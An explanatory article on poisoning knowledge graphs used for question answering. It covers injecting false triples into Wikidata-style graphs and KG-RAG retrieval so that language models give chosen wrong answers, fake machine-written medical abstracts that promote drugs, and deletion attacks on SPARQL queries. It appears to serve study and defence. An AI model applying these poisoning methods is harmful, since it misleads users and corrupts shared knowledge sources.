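# Injecting false facts into knowledge graphs used for question answering

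## How do systems answer questions from a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph is a store of facts, each of which links two things by a named relation. For example, "capital of" links Paris to France. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its present popularity to 2012, when Google announced the graph behind its search engine. Amazon, Microsoft, Uber and many other companies later announced their own. Search engines, digital assistants and chatbots draw answers from these graphs, so anyone who can add facts to a graph can try to change the answers. Security researchers call this poisoning, which means changing the data that a system learns from or looks up so that its outputs change. How well poisoning works depends a good deal on how the system gets from the question to the answer.

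### A small graph

A knowledge graph stores facts about entities, such as people, places, films and prizes. A relation is a named kind of link between entities, and a triple is one fact, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). The six triples below describe the 2016 American film *Manchester by the Sea* and a little geography. They expand on an example that *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses to show how a false fact can mislead a language model.

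- (Manchester by the Sea, directed by, Kenneth Lonergan)
- (Manchester by the Sea, starring, Casey Affleck)
- (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, Manchester)
- (Manchester, city of, Massachusetts)
- (Massachusetts, part of, United States)
- (England, part of, United Kingdom)

Manchester here is a town in Massachusetts, officially called Manchester-by-the-Sea, where the crew shot part of the film. The English city is a separate entity. Large graphs usually give each entity a unique identifier to keep such namesakes apart, but people and programs that use only the name can still confuse them.

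One step along a relation from one entity to another is a hop, and a chain of hops is a path. The question "In which country did the crew film *Manchester by the Sea*?" is a multi-hop question, because the answer lies three hops away:

Manchester by the Sea → *filmed in* → Manchester → *city of* → Massachusetts → *part of* → United States

The film is the topic entity, which the question mentions and from which the search starts. Zhao and colleagues use the term relation path for the sequence of relations along the path (filmed in, city of, part of), without the places it passes through. The same sequence would work for any other film in a graph that records locations the same way.

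### Four ways to the answer

The most direct way is a formal query. SPARQL, the query language that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes for graphs of triples, works with patterns: triples in which a variable, beginning with a question mark, may stand in for an entity or a relation. For the film question the query might read:

```
SELECT ?country
WHERE {
  :ManchesterByTheSea :filmedIn ?town .
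  ?town :cityOf ?state .
  ?state :partOf ?country .
}
```

The database looks for every way to fill in the variables so that all three patterns match triples in the graph. Here there is only one (Manchester, Massachusetts, United States), so the database returns United States. Under W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), a query may have no solution, one or several, and the database returns all of them without assessing which is more likely to be true. That version is still the current standard, and W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) was a working draft in June. Queries can also contain path expressions, which match chains of any length, such as "any number of *part of* steps".

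An AI agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools, may write the database queries itself, run them and revise them based on the results. In *Agentic SPARQL*, Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 do this on data spread over several databases. The model answered only 42 to 45 percent of the questions correctly, although 97 to 98 percent of its queries ran.

An embedding model instead ranks candidate answers. It represents each entity and relation as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the triples in the graph, and a scoring function combines the vectors of any triple into a number for how likely that triple is. The film question has to be written as a single triple with one end missing, such as (Manchester by the Sea, country of filming, ?). Suppose the graph records a country of filming for other films but not for this one. The model scores every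 entity as a possible tail, a task called link prediction, and United States should come out near the top because it is the country of filming for other films with Massachusetts locations. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a graph that lacks the link between Obi-Wan Kenobi and *Star Wars*. A model might predict that link because the facts around Spock and *Star Trek* have a similar structure. Unlike a formal query, which can return nothing, an embedding model always produces a ranking, even when every candidate is wrong.

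Other systems extend the idea to questions of several steps by computing a vector for the whole question. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a system starts with the vectors of the known entities and transforms them step by step. For the film question, it takes the vector of *Manchester by the Sea*, applies learned operations for "filmed in", "city of" and "part of" in turn, and looks up which entities have vectors closest to the result. The closest should be United States. Another operation, intersection, combines conditions. For example, a question about "the film that Kenneth Lonergan directed and Casey Affleck starred in" starts from the two people and narrows down to what they have in common. This approach is attractive partly for its speed, since the time needed for exact matching tends to grow exponentially with the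 size of the query, and partly because it tolerates missing triples.

Finally, a system can give facts from the graph to a language model. Engineers call this graph retrieval, or KG-RAG (retrieval-augmented generation with a knowledge graph). *LSP-RAG* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the system expands outwards from the entities in the question to collect relevant triples, then puts them into the prompt as evidence. For the film question, the prompt would contain the question and the triples for the town, the state and the country, and the model would write "United States". According to Zhao and colleagues, some retrievers select single triples whose vectors resemble that of the question, some retrieve a connected piece of the graph, and some use a language model to propose relation paths and then look for matching paths in the graph. The model that writes the answer also uses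 knowledge from its training, which may agree or conflict with the retrieved facts.

### Missing facts

The toy graph gives one filming location, but the crew also worked in Beverly, Gloucester, Salem and other Massachusetts towns, which a query for filming locations would miss. Real graphs have many such gaps. Nickel and colleagues noted in 2015 that film entries sometimes list only the main actors, and that Freebase, a large graph of general knowledge, lacked a place of birth for 71 percent of the people in it, even though its schema made that field mandatory. Wikidata, the graph that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, is only a little fuller today. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined the entries for 6.5 million people in a snapshot of 6 August 2026 and found that 63.86 percent had no birthplace listed and only 38.26 percent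 had a citizenship listed.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why knowledge graphs are incomplete. People and programs compile them from websites, textbooks and articles that are themselves incomplete. Some documents exist only on paper or on web pages that nothing links to. Extraction software misses facts in the text, and human editors run out of time.

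A missing triple can therefore be read in two ways. The closed-world assumption treats whatever the graph lacks as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small graph that lists Poland as Marie Curie's only country of citizenship. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The "no" is correct, but the same reasoning would wrongly deny that she was a French citizen. An open-world system, however, can almost never answer "no". In an example from *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a system using a graph with 500 songs by Bob Dylan cannot rule out that he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu unless the graph names a different composer. Hogan and colleagues describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats selected parts of a graph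 as complete. Most web-scale graphs nevertheless use the open-world assumption.

Attackers benefit from the fact that graphs grow by adding true facts they lacked before, because a curator cannot judge whether a triple is true by whether it is new.

Missing triples also affect some methods more than others. Without (Manchester, city of, Massachusetts), the SPARQL query above returns nothing, and a retriever that follows the graph's links finds no path to a country. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, report that most systems built on language models have this weakness, and that a stronger language model alone does not make up for the missing evidence. Methods that compute with vectors can work around missing triples by generalising from the triples that are present, some of which an attacker may have added. Cochez, Alivanistos and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Answering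 of Graph Queries*, describe the aim as answering queries "as if the graph were complete".

### One false edge

Now add one triple to the toy graph: (Manchester, city of, England). It is false, since the Manchester in this graph is the town in Massachusetts, though a person who knew only the name would see nothing odd in it. It also brings in no new entity and no new relation. But a second path of three hops now leads away from the film:

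Manchester by the Sea → *filmed in* → Manchester → *city of* → England → *part of* → United Kingdom

The added fact is an injected triple, and United Kingdom is the target answer, the wrong answer that the attacker wants the system to give. The first and last hops are true and were already in the graph, so the attacker only had to add the false middle hop that connects them.

The false path has the same relations in the same order as the true path, so any search for the pattern (filmed in, city of, part of) will find both. The SPARQL query now returns two countries. A language model with both paths in its prompt has to choose between them, and in Zhao and colleagues' example, which is an illustration and not a measured result, it answers United Kingdom. The attacker has deleted nothing, so United States is as easy to reach as before. The model's answer depends on which paths the retriever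 returns and on what the language model learned about the film in training. Real graphs lack many true links, and if this one had lacked the link between Manchester and Massachusetts, the search would have found only the false path.

### Measures and test sets

For systems that rank candidates, researchers mostly report two numbers. Hits@k is the share of queries with a right answer among the top k. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer. Suppose a model handles two queries and ranks the right answer first in one and fourth in the other:

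Hits@1 = 1/2 = 0.5, and Hits@10 = 2/2 = 1
MRR = (1/1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625

Facts missing from the graph distort these numbers. A model that ranks Beverly first as a filming location is right about the world, but a test that uses the toy graph as its answer key counts this as an error. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) mathematically analyzes how ranking measures degrade when true facts are missing. In research on attacks, the safest way to use these measures is probably to compare one model's scores on the same queries before and after the false facts are added.

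Systems that return a set of answers need other measures. Precision is the share of the returned answers that are right, recall is the share of the right answers that the system returned, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Exact match is a stricter measure, the share of questions for which the returned set and the correct set are identical. If a system answers the film question with both United States and United Kingdom, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2/3, but the question counts as zero for exact match. An attack that adds a single wrong answer can therefore reduce a question's exact match to zero even when the system still returns the right answer.

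All of these measure damage, whereas the attack success rate measures whether the attacker got what they wanted. It is the share of attacked questions to which the system gives the target answer. If the attacker wanted "United Kingdom" and the poisoned system answers "France", the system has failed its user, but the attack does not count as a success. Zhao and colleagues consider this rate too coarse when a system returns several answers at once, so they add three measures: the share of the returned answers that are target answers, the share of questions on which a target answer comes first, and the mean reciprocal rank of the highest-ranked target answer. For the system that returned both countries, the first of these is 1/2.

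Research in this area often uses three public graphs: Freebase, which was built by volunteers and automatic extraction; Wikidata, which volunteers edit; and DBpedia, which software extracts from Wikipedia, mostly from the fact boxes beside articles. Two sets of questions with answers in Freebase are standard tests. WebQSP (WebQuestionsSP) has 1,628 test questions, of which about two thirds need one hop and the rest need two. CWQ (Complex WebQuestions) has 3,531 test questions and is harder, since about a fifth of them need three or more hops.

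Experiments on these sets usually search a small extract of Freebase, a graph that Nickel and colleagues put at 637 million facts in 2015. Each question comes with its own extract, which contains the triples within a certain distance of the question's topic entity, about 4,200 on average in both sets. Zhao and colleagues insert their false triples directly into these extracts, so the retriever selects from a few thousand triples rather than hundreds of millions.

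## How can false facts get into a knowledge graph?

In the Manchester example, one false triple was enough to create a second path to a wrong country. To add it in practice, an attacker must be able to write to the graph or to a source it copies from. Published attacks differ a good deal in the access, goals and knowledge they assume an attacker has.

### Goals, knowledge and edits

The most specific goal is to make the system give a chosen answer, such as United Kingdom for the film question. Some attackers accept any wrong answer. In *LoSA*, Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025) count their attack as a success whenever the system's answer changes. A backdoor attack affects every question that contains a chosen pattern. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the attacker wants a security system to recommend resetting passwords for any malware that targets BusyBox, a software package common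 on small devices, although this remedy does nothing against some of that malware. An attacker may also want to make the system worse at everything, as in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024). Attackers with narrower goals usually want all other answers to stay the same, because side effects attract attention.

Xi and colleagues classify an attacker's knowledge by whether it concerns the graph, the answering model or the questions. Their attacker has part of the graph and knows which type of embedding the system uses, but has not seen the questions users will ask. Zhao and colleagues' attacker can read the whole graph and knows the question, but does not see the retriever, the language model or the model's answers. They also assume that the attacker does not know the right answer, which is stricter than necessary because someone who can read the whole graph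 can often look the answer up.

The edits themselves have a simple formal description. Let T be the set of triples in the graph, A the triples that the attacker adds and D the triples that the attacker deletes. The poisoned graph is then

T′ = (T \ D) ∪ A, where |A| + |D| ≤ K

and K is the budget. Altering a triple amounts to one deletion and one addition. In Zhao and colleagues' attack D is empty, A contains only entities and relations that the graph already has, and the budget applies to each question separately. Pokharel and colleagues do the reverse: they only delete, so A is empty. The Manchester attack needs K = 1. With K = 2 the attacker could also delete (Manchester, city of, Massachusetts), and only the false path would remain.

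Let f(q, T) be the system's answer to question q. An attacker with a target answer a wants f(q, T′) = a, and a backdoor attacker wants this for every question that contains the pattern. An attack without side effects leaves f(q, T′) = f(q, T) for all other questions.

### Poisoning by training and by lookup

A false triple can take effect when the system looks something up. A SPARQL query returns the second country as soon as the triple is in the database, and stops returning it once someone deletes the triple. Zhao and colleagues' attack also takes effect at lookup, because it changes what the retriever can find without changing the language model.

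A new triple takes longer to affect an embedding model, because the model learned its vectors from an earlier version of the graph and they don't change until the operator trains it again. After that, a false triple about Manchester can shift the scores of other triples about the city, because they all share one vector for Manchester. Deleting the false triple has no effect until the next round of training. Choosing which edit to make is also harder for the attacker. According to *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), there are millions of possible edits even in test graphs with only thousands of entities, and the effect of each one depends on the training.

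### Open editing

Wikidata is the obvious place to add a false fact because people can edit it without registering. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) report in *WiDiff* that it has more than 120 million items and receives 300 to 1,100 edits a minute from people and bots.

The best measurements of vandalism are about ten years old. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) counts 82.7 million manual edits to Wikidata between October 2012 and June 2016. Trusted editors had undone 198,147 of them, or 0.24 percent, with a tool reserved mainly for vandalism. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) reports a manual check of 1,000 edits undone with this tool, of which 86 percent were vandalism. But so were 11 of 1,000 edits that nobody had flagged. Applied to the larger count,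 that share suggests some 800,000 missed cases, four times as many as the editors caught. This estimate is rough because it rests on eleven edits. It may well be too low for the kind of false fact that matters here, because the reviewer saw only the content of each edit and would probably have passed a false but ordinary-looking birthplace.

About 40 percent of the vandalism in the 2015 study affected structured content, meaning triples and links to Wikipedia pages. Most of the rest affected names and descriptions. Anonymous users committed 86 percent of the vandalism, and frequent targets included Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi and Justin Bieber. Most of the vandals were probably not trying to poison a question-answering system.

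*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) uses newer data, a set of 4.8 million human edits from September 2021 to September 2023. The set includes every reverted edit, apart from self-reverts and edit wars, but only a sample of the others, so it does not give an overall rate, though it still allows comparisons between types of edit. In this dataset, editors reverted 11 percent of insertions, 29 percent of changes to existing content and 35 percent of removals. This fits the common assumption that adding a fact is the least conspicuous edit, although it could also mean that people who add things are more often honest. Vandalism lasted more than twice as long in non-English text as in English text.

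### From a short-lived edit to a wrong answer

Several false facts have spread from a public source into a commercial product. McNeal's *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026) reports that on 12 August 2026, Google's results for Altman included a date of death, although he was alive. According to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), someone had added a false report of his killing to Wikipedia at 9:47 GMT, and it stayed there until 10:29. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, said that volunteers had reverted the day's malicious edits within 1 to 43 minutes. The OECD's incident monitor classed this as an AI incident in *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). However, tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* traces the error to Google's Knowledge Graph,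 which fills the information panels automatically from public sources, and not to a language model.

Earlier false edits also reached users through voice assistants and search results. In 2017 a vandal changed Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got "Despacito", a pop song. In July 2018 a Wikidata user gave the comics writer Stan Lee a date of death, and Apple's assistant Siri repeated it. Gizmodo reported that the incident lasted less than a day. In May 2018 an edit adding "Nazism" to the California Republican Party's ideology lasted under a minute on Wikipedia, but Poynter (2018) reported that it still reached Google's panel.

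Quick correction at the source is only a partial safeguard. If a product copies a false fact in the minute before it is corrected, the fact stays in the product until the next update. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer* traced an offensive Siri answer to its apparent origin, a stored copy of a Wikipedia edit from June 2017. Users had been noticing the answer for two months, and by then the Wikipedia page it linked to was blank.

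All of these edits were crude or concerned famous people, so many readers could notice them. Errors that look credible can last far longer. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), a study led by Haohan Shi of Northwestern University, classes 845 Wikipedia citations of retracted scientific papers as problematic. Editors had not corrected 32.9 percent of them when the researchers collected the data. For citations that were already on Wikipedia when the journal retracted the paper, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, as Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports. A plausible false triple injected into a graph probably has more in common with these citations than with the "Despacito" edit, although the citations are in an encyclopedia and nobody added them to deceive.

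### Papers, reports and web pages

Many knowledge graphs are built with software that reads text and turns sentences into triples. An attacker can add false facts to such a graph without having access to it, by planting them in text that the software will read. Xi and colleagues point to security graphs, which must quickly take in new threat reports from open sources and can pick up false ones. False relations planted in text can also affect language models that build their own graph from documents, a separate case discussed later.

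*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed test of this route, which examined whether one fake abstract could make a chosen drug look like a treatment for a chosen disease. The researchers built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from 3,818,528 real abstracts in Medline, a database of medical papers. Software marks the names of these entities in each sentence, works out how the grammar connects two of them, and looks up which relation that connection usually expresses. If sentences disagree about a pair, the software uses the majority's relation. A single sentence can therefore link a pair that no paper has linked before, because no other sentences contradict it. An embedding model trained on the graph then ranks the drugs for each disease.

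Yang and colleagues first tested the ranking alone by adding one false link between a drug and a disease directly to the graph. This raised the share of promoted drugs that ranked first for the disease from 0.3 to 48.2 percent, and the share in the top ten from 1.9 to 64.3 percent. They used three embedding models, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, which score triples in different ways. ConvE was the least affected, which they attribute to most of its parameters being shared across the whole graph, so that one new link changes them less.

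The researchers then tested the extraction step. For each of 2,000 drug-disease pairs without a link, they took a real abstract and swapped in the names of the drug and disease. They tried four extraction programs and could get each one to link at least 30 percent of the pairs. Even after they replaced 60 percent of the words, which would hide the copying from plagiarism software, at least 20 percent still produced a link.

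The full attack, called Scorpius, combines the two stages. A direct link between drug and disease might look suspicious, so the program also considers links among entities close to either of them. It estimates how much each link would raise the drug's rank and how plausible the embedding model would rate it, then picks one that scores well on both. ChatGPT writes an abstract around a sentence expressing that link, and BioBART, a smaller biomedical language model, rewords it. The test covered 400 drug-disease pairs, matching each of the 80 drugs mentioned most often in Medline with five random diseases. With one such abstract among 3.8 million real ones, 71.3 percent of the pairs moved from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

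Promoting a drug for all diseases at once was much harder with a single abstract. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, so the main result, based on 80 familiar drugs, may understate the risk for obscure ones. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison. A graph built from bioRxiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed, was easier to poison than an equally large one built from reviewed papers.

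Yang and colleagues also tried to stop their own attack by filtering out links that looked wrong. The strictest filter weakened the attack considerably but also removed many true links. GPT-4 missed 78.2 percent of the fake abstracts even at a strict detection setting, and human evaluators could not easily tell them from real ones.

This result has several limits. Yang and colleagues put the abstracts into the collection themselves, so they did not test whether a journal or preprint server would have accepted the papers. They used only abstracts and ignored publication dates. They chose the false link using the trained vectors of the graph they were attacking. An outsider could build something similar from public data, but perhaps not identical. They measured a drug's rank, not whether any scientist acted on it. They also used language models that are now old, GPT-3.5 by default and GPT-4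 for comparison, and expected better ones to make the attack stronger.

### Other people's data

A curator who accepts neither public edits nor unreviewed papers may still import data from other organisations. Xi and colleagues argue that even cautious fields such as biomedicine increasingly need third-party data, because their graphs have become too large to build alone, and that these datasets contain misinformation. They draw this argument from earlier literature and did not measure it. Still, the Siri cases are examples of this route, because Wikidata is a third-party dataset for Apple.

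Inside a company, many employees and programs may be able to write to the same graph. The closest experiment to this situation is by Pokharel and colleagues, who deleted triples by sending a command to the database's update endpoint, the address at which it accepts changes. They then asked the question again using MST5, which translates questions into SPARQL. The experiment tests what happens once someone has write access, but provides little evidence of how often the wrong person has it. That depends on access control, which the discussion of defences covers.

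Organisations can also train an embedding model together without sharing their graphs, which is called federated learning. Each participant trains on its own triples and sends the resulting vectors or updates to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. A dishonest participant can train on false triples and so influence the vectors that everyone else receives. Zhou and colleagues studied such attacks in 2024. The attacks do not quite fit the formal definition above, because they change the victim's model but not its triples, so checking every fact in the victim's graph would not reveal them.

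### Realistic assumptions and laboratory shortcuts

The evidence supports some important assumptions in the attack papers. Outsiders can download all of Wikidata and add triples to it, and a single false fact can be enough to change what a large company's product tells its users. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an attacker has a small budget and adds triples without deleting any. Zhao and colleagues justify leaving out deletions partly by saying that Wikidata requires extra permissions for changing or deleting facts. That seems too strong, because anonymous users made 24 percent of the changes to existing content and 14 percent of the removals in Trokhymovych and colleagues' data. A cautious attacker might still choose only to add triples.

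It is less clear that such incidents would also affect answers to multi-hop questions. A panel displays a date of death exactly as the vandal wrote it, whereas a triple such as (Manchester, city of, England) has to serve as an intermediate step in a longer path. None of the documented cases involved a triple used this way.

The largest shortcut is probably Zhao and colleagues' use of prepared extracts from Freebase. Google has since shut Freebase down, so nobody could now repeat the attack by editing the original. On a live graph, a false triple would first have to get past the volunteers and still be there when the operator copies the graph. It would then likely get from the copy into the extract more easily, because the false paths start at the topic entity. The experiments therefore measure the effect of false triples that are already in the extract, but not how likely they are to get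 there.

Assuming that the attacker knows the question in advance is a milder assumption. For example, many people will ask whether a celebrity has died, so an attacker can prepare for that question. The backdoor attack is more realistic for rarer questions, because the attacker only has to guess a pattern that some future question will contain.

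## What happens when a formal query runs on an altered graph?

A database returns whatever matches a formal query, so the query's form largely determines how adding or deleting a triple can change the answers.

### Queries that only join conditions

Pokharel and colleagues illustrate their attack with the question "Who is the daughter of the person who discovered radium?" The query joins two conditions: somebody discovered radium, and that person has a child. (Asking for any child makes no difference here, because the Curies had only daughters.) A small graph for this question might contain six triples:

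- (Marie Curie, discovered, radium)
- (Pierre Curie, discovered, radium)
- (Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie)
- (Marie Curie, child, Ève Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, child, Ève Curie)

The query returns Irène and Ève. Suppose an attacker adds (Marie Curie, child, Hélène Langevin-Joliot), which is false but close to the truth, since Hélène is Irène's daughter. The query then also returns Hélène. The attacker could also falsify the other hop. If the graph already lists Ernest Rutherford's daughter Eileen, adding (Ernest Rutherford, discovered, radium) makes her an answer. In both cases the query still returns Irène and Ève.

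Adding triples to a graph never removes an answer to a query that only joins conditions with "and", which database researchers call a conjunctive query. Each answer rests on a set of triples, one for each condition, and adding other triples leaves that set in place. Deleting triples never creates a new answer, because any answer the query returns after the deletion rests on triples that were also in the original graph.

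Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison call a query with this property monotone. If q(T) is the set of answers that query q returns on the triples T, then

if T ⊆ T′, then q(T) ⊆ q(T′)

Inserting triples can therefore add wrong answers, and deleting triples can remove right ones, but an attacker needs both to replace a right answer with a wrong one. To make Eileen Rutherford the only answer, the attacker would have to add the false discovery triple and delete the two true ones.

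Adding a wrong answer usually takes few insertions, and never more than the number of conditions in the query. It takes fewer if the graph already contains part of the false path. The number of edits needed to remove a right answer depends on how many separate paths lead to it.

### Queries that rank, count or exclude

The query for "Which is Saturn's largest moon?" also has two conditions, that the moon orbits Saturn and that it has a recorded diameter. But the query then sorts the matches by diameter and keeps only the largest. The right answer is Titan, about 5,150 kilometres across, and the next largest is Rhea, at about 1,530.

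Adding a single false triple, (Ganymede, orbits, Saturn), can make a query for Saturn's largest moon return Ganymede instead of Titan. Ganymede orbits Jupiter, but at about 5,270 kilometres across it is slightly larger than Titan, so the query returns it if the graph already records its diameter. Deleting (Titan, orbits, Saturn) from the original graph would change the answer to Rhea.

The two conditions are still monotone. The insertion lengthened the list of candidates and the deletion shortened it, as before. The replacement happens at the last step, when the query keeps only the top candidate. Counting has a similar effect, because one extra moon replaces the correct count with a wrong one.

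Excluding entities in a query reverses the usual effects of adding and deleting triples. For example, "Which of Marie Curie's daughters did not win a Nobel Prize?" should return Ève. Adding (Ève Curie, received, Nobel Peace Prize) removes her from the answers, and deleting the triple for Irène's chemistry prize adds Irène.

*Provenance for SPARQL queries* (2012) identifies three SPARQL constructs that break monotonicity: MINUS, NOT EXISTS and OPTIONAL. MINUS and NOT EXISTS exclude matches. OPTIONAL adds detail where the graph has it, so a new triple can replace an incomplete row with a fuller one. *Incomplete Information in RDF* (2012) shows that SELECT queries that only join conditions, combine alternatives and filter results are monotone.

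Most queries in practice seem to be of the safer kind. *On the Statistical Analysis of Practical SPARQL Queries* (2016) classified about 1.09 million queries and found 65.6 percent of them monotone. Another 34.4 percent were only weakly monotone, meaning new triples can add detail to an answer but cannot remove what it already contained. Only 418 queries were neither. These data are at least ten years old, and the mix may well differ for questions that people ask in ordinary language.

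Wikidata has its own exception, because editors can rank each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Wikimedia's *RDF binding*, part of the documentation for Wikidata's software, describes an export that leaves out deprecated statements. If an item has both preferred and normal statements for a relation, this export keeps only the preferred ones. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe the same rule for simple queries on Wikidata's query service.

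Suppose the graph with the film *Manchester by the Sea* followed this rule, and the attacker gave (Manchester, city of, England) preferred rank while the true triple had normal rank. The query would then return only United Kingdom. The query is still monotone, but the false statement hides the true triple before the query runs, so one edit has the effect of both an insertion and a deletion.

### How many deletions remove an answer?

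Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, define the resilience of a yes-or-no query as the smallest number of facts that someone would have to delete to turn a "yes" into a "no". In the notation used for the budget, where D is the set of deleted triples,

resilience of q on T = the smallest |D| for which q(T \ D) is empty

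To apply this to one answer among several, they first write the answer into the query, as in "Is Irène a child of someone who discovered radium?" On the Curie graph, the resilience of this query is 2, because one path to Irène goes through Marie, another through Pierre, and the two paths share no triple. The attacker could delete either the two discovery triples or the two triples that name Irène as a child, but deleting the discoveries would also remove Ève from the answers. Minimising the number of deletions and minimising the loss of other answers are therefore different problems, and Freire and colleagues treat them separately.

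Resilience is easy to compute for a question like this one. The relevant triples form paths from radium through its discoverers to Irène. Removing the answer means deleting enough triples to break every path, and fast algorithms can find the smallest set that does this. The method works for any chain of conditions in which each relation occurs only once.

It fails for some queries whose conditions form a loop, such as "Does anyone work for a company based in the town where they were born?" The three conditions link a person to a company, the company to a town, and the town back to the person. Freire and colleagues proved that computing the resilience of this triangle query is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a database. Each true-or-false variable becomes a ring of triangles, and there are exactly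 two ways to break the ring with the fewest deletions, one standing for "true" and the other for "false". Further triangles represent the puzzle's conditions, and a choice of deletions breaks all of these without extra deletions only if it solves the puzzle.

A triad is a set of three conditions, any two of which connect through shared variables without using a variable from the third. For queries that use each relation once, resilience is NP-complete if the query contains a triad and easy otherwise. The check for triads ignores conditions that are never worth attacking, so adding a condition can make a query easier. Suppose the question asks for a physicist who works for a company in their home town. Deleting the triple that makes Anna a physicist removes every match involving her, so deleting her employer or birthplace is never better. The check therefore ignores the employer and birthplace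 conditions, which leaves too few for a triad and makes the question easier than it would be without the physicist condition.

Queries that use the same relation twice are harder to classify. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) shows that triads still make the problem hard and that new hard cases appear. In *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (2024), Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues prove that the problem is already hard for a path that uses one relation twice, such as a query that checks whether a graph contains any grandparent by looking for two "child" steps in a row. A complete classification of conjunctive queries that repeat relations remains open.

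These hardness results give little protection against an attacker, because they concern the worst cases on large graphs, and a question about one entity often involves only a few triples. Targeting one answer can also remove the difficulty. If the attacker only wants Anna to disappear from the list, the triangle becomes a chain that starts and ends with her, and the fast method works again. Any set of deletions within the budget is also enough for the attacker, even if it is not the smallest.

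### The LoSA experiment

Pokharel and colleagues tested their deletions on MST5, a system that translates questions into SPARQL queries. Srivastava, Ma and colleagues built the system in *MST5* (2024) by training mT5, a multilingual language model, on questions paired with queries. The model receives the question, grammatical tags and the identifiers of entities that a separate program has recognised. It does not use the graph while writing the query, so deleting triples changes what the query finds but should not change the query.

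The researchers started with 486 questions. They dropped 216 that lacked a valid query or answer and another 62 whose answers were not entities with identifiers, such as dates and numbers. That left 208 questions, none of which ask for a count. The graphs were a 2016 version of DBpedia and a 2020 version of Wikidata.

For each question, MST5 writes a query and the database runs it on the intact graph. The LoSA attack then collects the triples that have the answer at either end and contain a relation from the query, taking a random sample if there are too many. It deletes the first few triples, up to the budget, runs the query again and compares the answers. LoSA does not look for the smallest set of deletions that would change the answer, so some of its deletions are wasted. For Irène, the list would include the triples for her own children, because these also use the relation "child".

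An attack counted as a success if the answer changed and was not empty. The success rates were:

| Deletions allowed | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 23.1% | 8.9% |

When Pokharel and colleagues also counted empty answers, the attack succeeded on about 70 percent of the questions on DBpedia and about 60 percent on Wikidata.

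The small differences in the table mean little, because with about 200 questions, chance alone could shift a rate by several points. Seven deletions may therefore not be the best number. Most of the percentages do not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 208, which suggests that the number of questions varied between runs.

Deletion can only shorten the list of answers to a query that joins conditions, not add a new one. Pokharel and colleagues describe the changed answers as plausible but wrong, which can't be true of all of them if the queries only joined conditions. If the radium query returned Ève alone, that would count as a success for LoSA, although Ève is a right answer. Queries that rank, like the one about Saturn's moons, can return wrong answers after a deletion. Questions with words such as "longest" or "oldest" were among the most vulnerable, along with questions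 that had several conditions or asked about indirect relationships. The paper does not separate shortened lists from false answers, so 33.3 percent is best read as an upper limit on how often the attack produced a false answer.

Shortened lists would also explain why more deletions lowered the success rate. On the Curie graph, two deletions can remove Irène and leave Ève, which counts as a success. Two more can remove Ève, and the empty answer counts as a failure. Pokharel and colleagues report that budgets above seven mostly produced empty answers. They also suggest that the attack may have removed irrelevant triples, but this explanation is weaker because deleting an irrelevant triple does not restore an answer that has already changed. For a question about the largest moon, by contrast, deleting Titan changes the answer to Rhea, and further deletions around Titan do not change it again.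 The fall from 33.3 to 23.1 percent on DBpedia therefore suggests that a substantial share of the successes were incomplete lists.

### Side effects

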